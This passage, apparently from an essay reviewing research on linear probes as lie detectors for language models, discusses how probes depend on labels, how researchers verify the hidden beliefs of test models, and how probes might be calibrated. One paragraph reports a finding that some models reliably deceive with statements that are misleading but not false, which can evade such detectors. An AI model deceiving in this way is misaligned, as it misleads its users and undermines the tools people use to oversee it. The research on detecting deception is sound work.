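Probes can't entirely replace a model's words as evidence, because researchers need those words, or labels of their own, to interpret the probe. Azaria and Mitchell needed labels to train their probes. Burns and colleagues trained theirs without labels, but used labels to decide which end of the probe's direction meant "true". Ying and colleagues treated the model's answer to a neutral question as its belief and used that belief to label its later answers as lies, so any mistake about the belief carried over into their results.

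Testing a lie detector raises the same problem. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* that researchers need models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, and show that many models trained for such tests do not. They therefore built 13 new models and verified the models' hidden beliefs from their written reasoning, which is itself an output.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss some deception. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

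Probes can be useful even though they depend on outside evidence. People calibrated early thermometers at the freezing and boiling points of water and then used them at other temperatures. Researchers can similarly calibrate a probe on settled facts and try it on other claims. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest a way to calibrate degrees of belief too. Researchers could tell the model that an urn holds six yellow balls and four purple ones and that someone will draw one at random, then label "The ball drawn is purple" with its probability, 0.4.

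But this works only if the probe's scale means the same thing for other claims and in other conversations, and the results on chakras and counting show that it sometimes doesn't. When a probe and an answer disagree about a settled fact, as in the tests for hidden knowledge, researchers can check which is right. They can't do that when the probe and the answer disagree about a contested claim, such as whether a higher minimum wage causes unemployment. They would have to intervene on the probe's direction and see whether the model's forecasts and policy advice changed too.
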